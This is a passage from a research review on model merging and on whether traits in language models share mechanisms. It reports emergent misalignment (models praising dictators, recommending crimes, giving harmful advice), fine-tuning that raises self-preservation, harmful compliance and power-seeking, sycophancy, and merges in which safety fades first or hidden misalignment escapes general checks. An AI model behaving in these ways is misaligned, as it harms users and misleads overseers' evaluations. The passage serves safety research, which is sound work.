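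But the safety score falls steeply. With 10% of the base model mixed in, Gemma keeps 98% of the improvement in following instructions and 80% of the increase in calibration error, but only 35% of the improvement in safety. At the same ratio, Qwen2.5-7B loses all of its safety improvement, dropping from 82.8 to 58.1, which is below the base model's 60.3. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed. The paper argues that no merge is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. But all the Qwen merges scored one to three points below their base model on ToxiGen.

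The same training process added all these traits to Gemma, and a single number scales them all, yet they fade at very different rates. The traits could still share a mechanism, since the tests may have different thresholds. ToxiGen seems to have a sharp one. Gemma's score hardly changes between 0% and 50%, which looks like a floor, and most of the improvement comes between 90% and 100%. The practical lesson for developers is clearer, because the results show that dilution can remove a safety trait before other traits.

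### When the parents solve the task differently

Skills that both parents share have so far survived averaging. They may be lost if the parents perform the task in different ways, because a barrier of high loss can then lie between the parents' weights.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested this with image classifiers. They added a small box to each picture in the standard CIFAR-10 set, and the box's position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these pictures learns to rely on the box, while one trained without boxes has to use the object itself. To find out what a network used, the team moved the box at random or replaced the picture behind it. They counted two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input left their performance unaffected.

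The team found a curved path of low loss between a network that used the box and one that ignored it, but could not find a straight one, even after reordering one network's hidden units to match the other's. They conjecture that two models must use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them after accounting for such symmetries. They prove this only for a small network on simplified data.

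Song and Zheng's survey credits the same work with the reverse inference, that models connected by a straight path have similar mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues are more careful, and treat connected models with different mechanisms as exceptions without ruling them out. The BERT models with different shortcuts may be such an exception, since straight lines between them crossed no barrier on ordinary reviews. But whether there is a barrier depends on the inputs. On the marked reviews, there was something like a barrier between the token-in-context and single-token models, because both did well and the models between them did not.

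Fine-tuning often fails to change which features a network relies on. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on data in which 60% of the pictures had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With a small learning rate (the size of each training step), the networks still classified pictures by the box 90.1% of the time when the image behind it was replaced. The team then added two terms to the training loss, one that pushed the network across a loss barrier and one that made it respond alike to pictures with and without boxes. The networks then followed the box only 8.8% of the time, which is about chance, and lost little accuracy on pictures without boxes. Models fine-tuned from one base may therefore all keep the base's bad habit, and averaging them would preserve it.

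Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers between BERT models that no one had deliberately given different traits. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In most pairs that use the same words, the second sentence does follow from the first, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. Such a model will wrongly classify "the judge thanked the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer thanked the judge".

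The team compared the five models that resisted this mistake best with the five that resisted it worst. Loss stayed low along the straight line between the weights of two models in the same group, but it rose to a barrier between models from different groups. This happened even though the team measured loss on ordinary test sentences, not trick questions.

The researchers sorted all the models into basins by measuring the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. Most models in the larger basin used sentence structure, though sometimes only as another shortcut, while those in the smaller basin treated a sentence as a bag of words. A model's basin predicted its mistakes much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. With longer training, models near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger basin, but those well inside either basin became more settled there.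 Models trained to recognise duplicate questions also formed two basins. When models were trained to judge grammar, those outside the main group were extremely rare.

These models had the same starting weights and the same training data, and chance still led them to different mechanisms.

### Barriers in larger language models

It is unclear how often merging removes such a trait in today's models. Fu and colleagues accept that small models with different mechanisms merge badly, but argue that large models fine-tuned from one checkpoint generally keep their abilities when merged. Their results support this, as do the mixtures of Gemma with its base model. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) makes the same argument about mixing a model tuned for quick answers with one tuned for long reasoning.

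Merging doesn't always restore what a model has forgotten. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that mixing Qwen2.5 Coder, a programming model, with the Qwen2.5 base model did not recover what the Coder model had forgotten. The researchers suspect this was because the two models' weights had drifted further apart than those in most merging studies. That explanation doesn't require a barrier between different mechanisms.

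A barrier can come from symmetries instead of different mechanisms. Symmetries are ways to rewrite a model's weights without changing its output. Reordering the hidden units is one, but language models have others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that allowing for these can shrink or even eliminate a barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applies a related method to independently trained language models. Juneja and colleagues looked only for reorderings of units, and found that none were needed. Their models' common starting point makes it less likely that another symmetry caused the barrier, but doesn't rule it out.

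The training procedure also matters. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) constructs a mathematical example in which two optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights, lead narrow networks to solutions on opposite sides of a barrier. The work on larger models mostly concerns loss and benchmark scores. No one seems to have repeated the BERT experiment on a current chat model, with traits such as sycophancy in place of the trick sentences.

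## What happens to emergent misalignment when models are merged?

*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports that broad misalignment survives a merge almost intact if both parents have it, but fades quickly if only one does. In the second case, it fades before the narrow bad behaviour that the same parent learned in training. This looks as if merging separates two coupled traits, but a single shared mechanism could also produce the difference.

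### Two behaviours from one fine-tuning run

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on a set of 48. Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports.

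Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment by having a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

A model trained on bad medical advice gives bad medical advice (the narrow behaviour) and misaligned answers to general questions (the broad behaviour). One training run produced both traits, but it is harder to establish whether they share a mechanism. Most of the evidence is about a slightly different question, whether models trained on different topics produce their *broad* misbehaviour in the same way.

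### Shared components in different models

The evidence on that question is fairly good. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning, process identical responses twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. For each of four unrelated topics, the differences in the model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) gave a small set of directions. These sets overlapped at 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

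Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while erasing the shared directions from its activations. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to zero, while erasing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for specific components. They fine-tuned three copies of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards a misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five of all three copies. They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the share of misaligned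 answers.

| Fine-tuning data | All heads fine-tuned | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another, they restored between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. Some of the evidence is weak because the tests used only nine prompts and one base model. A head's output also reflects changes in earlier layers, so the experiment does not identify which weight changes are responsible.

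Nadaf had less success in repairing a model after training. He removed only 36% of the misalignment by erasing the shared directions while a misaligned model generated its answers, and three ways of editing the directions out of the weights failed. The two studies are compatible, because replacing the whole output of five heads removes more than erasing a few directions, and the models differ in size. Both interventions left some misalignment, so neither study has found everything that makes a trained model misbehave.

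*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and that current analyses provide only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this was an artefact of response length. Once the researchers controlled for length, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Nadaf replies that the difference in length arose in the safe answers the team had generated for its own experiments, so it casts no doubt on earlier datasets. He also points out that the argument about internal signatures rests on correlations between checkpoints, with no intervention. His reply seems right, but emergent misalignment may still be brittle. Nadaf himself cites a 2026 paper that largely failed to reproduce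 it across open-weight models.

### Do the narrow and broad behaviours share a mechanism?

Nadaf's experiment does not settle this. Erasing the shared directions during training eliminated both the narrow behaviour and the broad one. A score for how well the model had learned to give bad advice in its training domain fell from 0.902 to zero. But that score came from the same alignment ratings as the broad measure, so anything that made all the answers look better would have lowered both. Nadaf accepts that the drop in the narrow score is not independent evidence.

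Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, did get models to learn a narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment. Before the harmful fine-tuning, they set to zero the weights that they estimated contributed most to a set of harmful responses, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. They estimated each weight's contribution by multiplying the weight by the gradient of the loss. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one topic also reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

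So a model can learn the narrow behaviour with much less of the broad one, at least when it has to learn with some weights missing. The two behaviours may still have shared weights in the original misaligned model. Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove using a misaligned model's answers to questions on its training topic, yet removing them also reduced misbehaviour on other topics. Most likely, the behaviours normally overlap, but a model can learn the narrow one using other weights.

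### When both parents are misaligned

Zhou and Rodolà merged LoRA adapters that other researchers had released, trained on either bad medical or risky financial advice. There was one adapter of each kind for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their measure of retention first subtracts the score of a model with no adapter:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (original score − base score)

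The base models scored zero on both kinds of misalignment, so here the subtraction makes no difference.

The medical and financial adapters had learned different narrow behaviours but the same broad misalignment. If merging passed on that misalignment in proportion to each parent's share, the merged model's rate would be the weighted average of the parents' rates. The first row for each model below gives the actual rate as a percentage of that average. The second row gives the medical adapter's retention when merged with a harmless adapter trained on an unrelated task.

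| Model and partner | 10% partner | 20% | 25% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 84% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 51% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 30% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

With a misaligned partner, 83% to 96% of the expected misalignment survived at every mixing ratio. At an equal mix the figures were 95% for Qwen and 92% for Llama, against 1% or less with a harmless partner. (The two kinds of row have slightly different baselines. With a harmless partner, proportional inheritance would leave 50% of the medical adapter's misalignment at an equal mix, so the fall to 1% is steep but not a fall from 100%.)

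This fits what *Fuse to Forget* found with planted shortcuts, where averaging preserved rules that both parent models had learned. It also supports the idea that the medical and financial models are misaligned in compatible ways. Half of the medical adapter produces almost no broad misalignment by itself. If half of the financial adapter worked through an unrelated mechanism, combining the halves should have reduced misalignment much more than it did. This isn't conclusive, because the financial adapters can be diluted more than the medical ones before they lose their misalignment, and half of one may produce a good deal of misalignment alone.

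One of Nadaf's results seems to conflict with the high retention that Zhou and Rodolà found by judging actual answers. He added together four adapters, each trained on harmful data from one topic, and measured how much more probable misaligned answers became. The sum raised their probability less than three of the four adapters each did alone. However, a model trained on *harmless* data from four topics scored almost the same as the merged model (115.2 against 115.6), although judges rated only 1% of its answers as misaligned. The measure evidently reflects much besides misalignment, so Nadaf's result is weak evidence against high retention.

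### When only one parent is misaligned

Zhou and Rodolà compared narrow and broad behaviour using two matched sets of eight questions, one medical and one general. For example, one general question asks what the model would wish for, and its medical counterpart sets the same question in a hospital. They merged the adapters by linear interpolation, with λ as the partner's share. In most tests they scaled the partner's changes in every module to the same size as the misaligned adapter's, so that a given λ meant the same amount of dilution for every partner.

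The broad behaviour faded before the narrow one. With the medical adapter on Qwen, the gap between them was 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.4, the merged model kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its narrow misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the merged models retained significantly more of the narrow behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly more of the broad behaviour in none. Most of the unclear cases were at λ = 0.1, where little had faded, or at high λ, where both behaviours had gone. Merging the Llama adapters with two other partners, trained on mathematics and on retrieval, also gave 22 out of 28.

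The gap between how much broad and narrow misalignment remained was sometimes small. When Zhou and Rodolà diluted the financial Qwen adapter with 25% random weight changes, the adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment and 88% of its narrow misalignment, compared with 38% and 67% for the medical adapter. The medical results are also better evidence because the released questions covered only medicine, and they had to write the financial questions themselves.

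The measurements depend on a language model's judgments of the answers. A second model from another developer agreed well with the first on 621 answers (κ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), as did one human on 62 answers (κ = 0.80). Changing the judge's cut-off for misalignment never reversed the order. All the merges used LoRA adapters, so it is unknown whether averaging complete models would produce the gap.

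### Unequal fragility

Plain averaging with a harmless partner scales all of the medical adapter's changes by the same factor, so it can't separate the narrow and broad behaviours the way breeding separates unlinked genes, even if they depend on separate weights. The partner also contains no version of the adapter that has one behaviour without the other. Something else must make one behaviour fade faster, and Zhou and Rodolà's control experiments suggest that it has little to do with the partner.

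Those experiments deleted parts of a misaligned adapter without merging it with anything. They kept random subsets of its weight changes at five densities, with three random seeds per density, for both base models. In all 30 cases, the narrow behaviour survived better than the broad one. Scaling the adapter down, again without merging, gave a similar result. The table compares retention after some of these deletions with retention after mixing the medical adapters with random weight changes.

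| Treatment of the adapter | Qwen, broad | Qwen, narrow | Llama, broad | Llama, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 75% of changes kept | 48% | 67% | 36% | 59% |
| Mixed with 25% random changes | 38% | 67% | 36% | 56% |
| Random 50% kept | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |
| Random 25% kept | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Largest 25% kept | 74% | 86% | 57% | 80% |

Deleting a random quarter of the changes does about as much damage as mixing in 25% of something else. This makes sense if both behaviours depend on many weights, because random deletion would then weaken the adapter's total effect much as scaling does. Deletion without rescaling also did harm quickly in the earlier work on DARE. Keeping a random half of the changes amounts to a crossover between the misaligned model and its base model. The result was close to that of an equal average, as the calculation for traits that depend on many weights predicts.

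Zhou and Rodolà conclude that only the narrow behaviour has redundancy. They rule out the possibility that the broad behaviour depends on many small changes, since keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserves most of the behaviour. But the data are also compatible with a single mechanism that has two thresholds.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that the adapter raises one internal quantity from 0 to 1, and that this quantity causes bad answers of both kinds. Each question gets a bad answer once the quantity passes a threshold. The thresholds are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1 for medical questions and between 0.55 and 1 for general ones. At strength s, the share of bad answers that remains is then

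(s − a) / (1 − a)

where a is the lowest threshold in the set, or zero if s is below a.

| Strength of the adapter | Broad, example | Broad, measured | Narrow, example | Narrow, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 78% | 78% | 83% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 11% | 10% | 33% | 37% |

The thresholds were chosen to match the Qwen results, so the fit is not evidence for the example. The example still shows that two behaviours with exactly the same cause can fade in the observed order. It also fits the merge of two misaligned parents. If the financial adapter raises the same quantity as the other adapter, half of each adds up to full strength and broad misalignment survives.

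Thresholds plausibly vary from question to question. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) found that misaligned models give more bad answers to prompts that leave more room for a coherent harmful answer, even when the topic and type of request are the same. Changing the judge's cut-off, as Zhou and Rodolà did, would not remove such differences, because they arise in the model that writes the answers.

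### The measurement that would say more

The merge of two misaligned parents is a better test, but Zhou and Rodolà reported only its broad misalignment. They note that each narrow behaviour in that merge comes from one parent, while the broad behaviour comes from both. If bad medical advice depended on its own weight changes, it should have faded at an equal mix while broad misalignment stayed at 95%. This would reverse the order seen with a harmless partner, where broad misalignment faded first, and fragility could not explain it because the narrow behaviour is the more robust of the two. If both behaviours depended on the quantity in the example above, bad medical advice should have survived too.

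Survival would be hard to interpret, though, because a broadly misaligned model gives bad answers on most subjects, including medicine. The financial parent may already fail the medical questions without having trained on any. Zhou and Rodolà chose not to test their financial adapters on medical questions for a similar reason. The result would measure how far misalignment had spread rather than what the adapters had learned. An experimenter would need to score the financial parent on the medical questions first, then check whether the merged model does worse than that parent alone would explain.

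The general and medical questions in the merging experiment are also very similar, differing only in topic. Askin and colleagues trained models on harmful data that combined three topics with four types of request, such as giving advice or summarising a text. Misalignment spread easily to new topics but less easily to new types of request. A question set that also changed the type of request might therefore separate narrow from broad misalignment more sharply.

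### An ability that no merge could create

Zhou and Rodolà also studied a helpful, unintended trait in activation oracles, which are models with adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The trait was the ability to discover a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. One oracle had learned to classify activations, another to answer questions about hidden instructions, and a third had trained on both tasks together. On prompts where the model without an adapter did not already reveal the word, the jointly trained oracle found it 23.7% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for either single-task oracle.

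Merging the two single-task adapters gave 6.2% to 12.6%, depending on the method and mixing ratio. The best merge had 53% of the joint oracle's success with secret words but 84% of its classification skill.

To see why, the team looked for the weighted sum of the two parents' weight changes that came closest to the joint oracle's changes. For the oracle based on Qwen3-8B, the best sum accounted for 37% of the squared size of the joint changes. Choosing separate weights for every module raised this only to 40%. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 30% and 33%. Used alone, the rest of the joint changes found no secret words. Adding it gradually to the best sum raised success almost linearly, from 9.7% to 23.7%.

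The parents' weight changes were nearly orthogonal (cosine similarities of 0.08 and 0.04), so they were not cancelling each other out. Joint training had made changes that neither parent had. These resemble new genetic mutations, which recombining the parents' variants cannot produce. Therefore, if a trait appears only after joint training, its absence from a merge is not evidence about whether it shares a mechanism with the trained skills.

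### Which merging method preserves most

The team repeated the one-sided merge with other methods, using fewer answers per test. These are the retention figures at a mixing weight of 0.2, written as broad/narrow misalignment.

| Method | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 55% / 70% | 44% / 69% |
| DARE | 56% / 76% | 43% / 69% |
| Magnitude pruning | 40% / 70% | 37% / 61% |
| DARE with TIES | 39% / 59% | 33% / 49% |
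| TIES | 26% / 50% | 14% / 36% |

Linear merging and DARE preserved the most of both behaviours, and TIES preserved the least. TIES is designed to reduce interference between tasks, and it removed the most misalignment, but it also removed much of the trained behaviour. Trimming small changes is probably not the main reason, because much survived when the team kept only the largest quarter. The relative gap between the behaviours was also wider with TIES (14% against 36% on Llama). An experimenter who used only TIES might take this as stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, even though the adapters and behaviours are the same in every row.

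### Does one misaligned parent spoil a merge?

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) repeats a warning by Hammoud and colleagues (2024) that a single misaligned parent "can dominate" the safety of the merged model. It proposes keeping merges close to an aligned base model and penalising movement along the directions that matter most for the base model's alignment.

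Zhou and Rodolà's results suggest that misalignment is not generally dominant. When merged with a harmless partner, the medical adapters lost their broad misalignment faster than their share of the merge fell. The financial adapter on Qwen was more resistant, and kept 87% of its broad misalignment when random changes made up a quarter of the merge. When they merged the adapters without matching their sizes, a mathematics partner still removed the broad behaviour before the narrow one. The retrieval partner was so strongly aligned that a 10% share removed both. Similarly, Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good examples from almost any combination of topic and request brought its rate of misalignment close to zero. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) interpolates between the weight changes of medical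 or financial specialists and those of a general aligned model, and reports that this makes the specialists safer without making them less useful in their fields.

The disagreement may come partly from what the bad parent lacks. Fine-tuning added both emergent misalignment and the refusal of harmful requests. Merging with a model that lacks the misalignment dilutes it, and merging with a model that doesn't refuse could dilute refusal in the same way. In the mixtures of Gemma with its base model, a 10% share of the base model removed most of the improvement in safety. A parent that never learned to refuse may therefore damage a merge more than one that learned to give bad medical advice.

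Zhou and Rodolà warn that a merged model may look safer than it is, even where the aligned partner's behavior dominates. Suppose a developer merges a suspect adapter into a harmless one and checks the result with general questions. At λ = 0.4, the medical adapter on Qwen would keep a tenth of its broad misalignment but more than a third of its tendency to give bad medical advice. The general questions would miss most of what remains, and a developer who did not know what the suspect adapter was trained on would not know to ask about medicine.

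## How else can a shared mechanism be detected?

Experimenters can also train a model on one trait and measure the others, or delete the weights that support one trait and see whether another weakens. Training can show that two traits are coupled but often leaves the reason unclear, because the training data may contain both traits. Deletion gives better evidence of a shared mechanism because it acts directly on the model's components. Unlike merging, it can also detect a mechanism that every available parent model has.

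### Training one trait and measuring the rest

When breeders select on one trait, others often change with it. Dudycha and colleagues relied on this correlated response when they picked out large and small water fleas and compared their other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They used 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, agreeableness and strict adherence to procedure, and raised each one in up to four ways:

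- a system prompt, meaning standing instructions, that asked for the trait
- eight example answers placed in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that a judge model rates highly for the trait

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Only Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods. After each run, the judge model rated the answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. Spillover from trait A to trait B is the change in B's score when the experimenters raise A:

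S(A→B) = score of B after raising A − score of B before

score of B = (average over test questions of log(q / (1 − q))) / σ_B, with q = (rating + 0.5) / 101

Dividing by σ_B, the standard deviation of B's values, puts all the traits on a common scale. The logarithm stretches both ends of the rating scale, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 50 to 54.

In the median run, the other traits moved 27% as far as the target trait. Some couplings are unwelcome. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation by 1.10.

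### The method changes the coupling

If a coupling were a fixed property of a model, the way the experimenters raised the first trait wouldn't matter much. Hunter and colleagues tested this by checking how well one set of spillovers predicted another. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the trait pairs are in the same order in both sets and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| What was predicted | Predictor | Rank correlation |
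|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning spillover | Fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning spillover | System prompts on the same model | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning spillover | Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning spillover from A to B | Fine-tuning spillover from B to A | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement-learning spillover | Reinforcement learning on the other models | 0.63 |
| Reinforcement-learning spillover from A to B | Reinforcement-learning spillover from B to A | 0.56 |

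Fine-tuning a different model predicted a model's spillover better than applying reinforcement learning to the model itself did. The 0.71 may mean that the models have similar internal mechanisms, but it could also come from a small-scale shared training history, since they learned from the same 50 answers per trait. If the answers that demonstrate cooperation also happen to be brisk, every model trained on them may become brisker, whatever its mechanisms.

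The team tried to prevent this by removing or rewriting questions whose example answers also differed on other traits. They accept that the data still never elicits one trait without affecting others. An earlier version of the experiment shows how much unintended content training data can carry. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from Qwen3-8B that weren't meant to show any particular trait. Llama's traits shifted towards Qwen's, and the shifts had a correlation of 0.90 with the original differences between the two models. When two other models wrote the answers, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.38.

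Reinforcement learning uses no example answers, so its spillover should depend more on which traits already go together in the model's own behaviour. This may be why the spillover is more symmetric. But the symmetry could also be an artefact of the judge model, which both sets the rewards and rates all the traits. If its criteria for A and B overlap, each trait will appear to raise the other.

### What asymmetry rules out

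Fine-tuning on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. The team ran each combination only once, but random variation probably isn't the main reason for such differences across the study, because very noisy results would not have agreed so well across models.

A simple calculation (mine, not the paper's) shows what asymmetry can mean. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two traits, and suppose that training on A moves the weights a short way along g_A. Then

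rise in B per unit rise in A = (g_A · g_B) / ‖g_A‖²

Training on B gives the same expression with ‖g_B‖² in the denominator. The product of the two ratios is cos² φ, where φ is the angle between the gradients. If both traits were only readings of one internal quantity, φ would be 0 and the product would be 1. Training on one trait could then have a strong effect on the other, with a negligible effect in reverse, only if the traits had very different scales.

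When two traits share only part of their mechanism, training one can affect the other more than the reverse. Suppose that A = u and B = u + 3v, where u and v are weights. Training to raise A by 1 also raises B by 1. Training to raise B by 1 mostly changes v, because B is more sensitive to v than to u, so A rises by only 0.1. The product of the two side effects is 0.1.

Weak symmetry is evidence against explaining each coupling by one fixed cause behind both traits, but the traits may still share some components. The calculation also assumes that training on trait A follows A's own gradient. Supervised fine-tuning instead fits the example answers, and answers written to show A may also show B even if answers written to show B don't show A.

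### Drift

Some of the spillover had little to do with the target trait. Hunter and colleagues define "drift" as the average spillover onto a trait from all the runs that targeted other traits. Unlike genetic drift, which is random, this drift tends to go the same way each time. Drift alone predicted fine-tuning spillover with a correlation of 0.58. On average, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised its claims of sentience by 0.72 and its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99.

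These shifts made the model more like its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Qwen3.5-9B. Fine-tuning on almost anything may undo part of what turned the base model into a well-behaved assistant.

Conner kept unselected lines of radishes as controls. Similarly, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times on data meant to elicit nothing in particular. In Qwen3.5-9B, the three traits above moved in the same directions as before but by less: 0.15, 0.15 and −0.34.

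Spillover should therefore be compared with drift, not with zero. Harmful compliance rose by 0.84 after cooperation training, averaged over three models. But the typical run on Qwen3.5-9B raised compliance by 0.56, so much of the rise may be unrelated to cooperation.

Some couplings seem to go beyond drift. The team subtracted each method's average spillover and looked for groups of traits that still moved together. Three groups appeared in all three models. The first combined narcissism, power-seeking, risk-taking and claims of superintelligence. The second combined agreeableness and care for the user, with punitiveness at the opposite end. The third combined honesty and humility with cooperation and rule-based ethics. Sycophancy was grouped with narcissism and power-seeking, not with agreeableness, which is surprising because training for warmth makes models more sycophantic.

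Drift could also mislead anyone who merges single-trait models. Averaging preserves what all the parents share, so the average of six such models might lose most of each trained trait but keep the full drift. An experimenter could mistake that drift for traits with an unusually robust shared mechanism.

### Merging personality traits

In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) merged separately trained traits. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for high and low levels of each Big Five personality trait (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which gave them ten task vectors. Adding a single vector changed its trait smoothly, and the scaling coefficient correlated above 0.9 with the trait's score on a personality questionnaire.

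The paper reports only the target trait for these merges, so it doesn't show whether the other four traits changed too. Scoring the 200 existing merged models on all five traits would have produced a table of how merging for one trait affects the others.

There are indirect signs that the vectors have much in common. When Sun and colleagues added five at once, the average correlation between coefficient and score fell to about 0.58. DARE, which drops weight changes at random, raised it to 0.65. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to interference between overlapping vectors, since the cosine similarities among the ten vectors were above 0.3. But the coefficients in this test only went up to 0.4, compared with 2.0 for single vectors, and a narrower range lowers a correlation by itself.

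The overlap is clearer when the team subtracts a vector. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting a low-trait vector raised the trait, but their own scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell in every case:

| Trait | Starting model | High-trait vector subtracted | Low-trait vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.24 | 2.28 | 3.44 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.76 | 3.22 |
| Extraversion | 2.80 | 1.35 | 2.75 |
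| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 2.60 | 3.60 |
| Neuroticism | 2.57 | 1.30 | 1.75 |

A rough model is that the high and low vectors for a trait share a common part and also have trait-specific parts pointing in opposite directions. The average of the two falls then estimates the effect of removing the common part, and half their difference estimates the trait-specific effect. The common effect is between 0.66 and 1.38 points and the trait-specific effect is between about 0.2 and 0.7, with the common effect larger for every trait.

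The vectors may share little more than a tendency to make the models talk like a person. After subtraction, the models' answers included disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, and a judge would probably score such answers low on all five traits. An experimenter who saw the five scores fall together might wrongly infer a shared mechanism for personality.

The training data could also couple the traits. It came from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which generated dialogues with the help of models trained on Facebook posts by people with known Big Five scores. It steered one trait at a time and did not control the other four. If agreeable people in the sample also tended to be conscientious, models that learned agreeableness from their posts would have learned some conscientiousness too. The paper reports that fine-tuned models reproduced human trait correlations more closely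 than prompted ones, as one would expect if the data contained those correlations.

### Deleting the weights behind sycophancy

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) examines a coupling between an unwanted trait, factual sycophancy, and a useful one, in-context updating. A model shows factual sycophancy when it endorses a claim it would otherwise reject, because the user seems to believe it. In-context updating is the broader habit of revising an answer after getting new information in the conversation. A good model should update when a reliable reference book corrects it, but not when a user merely states a wrong answer.

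Models that defer more to users also defer more to sources described as trustworthy. When the user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 5 98% of the time. In half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so Opus 5 also rejected many correct suggestions. System prompts that warned only against deferring to the user reduced how often models adopted suggestions from either source, and the two reductions correlated at 0.87.

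These correlations do not establish a shared mechanism. Opus 5 might hold its first answer more confidently, as Shapira and colleagues point out, so any contrary claim would sway it less. A warning about the user might also make a model sceptical in general.

For a stronger test, they deleted weights in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a method developed by Orgad and colleagues for harmful responses. They collected 512 cases in which each model had abandoned a correct answer because the user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For each weight w, they estimated how setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ on the sycophantic answer:

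predicted change = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

A positive value means that deleting the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. A weight's pruning score is the average of these values over the 512 cases. Its preservation score is the average absolute size of the predicted change on 512 ordinary questions and instructions. They protected the 0.005% of weights in each table with the highest preservation scores, then set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest pruning scores to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

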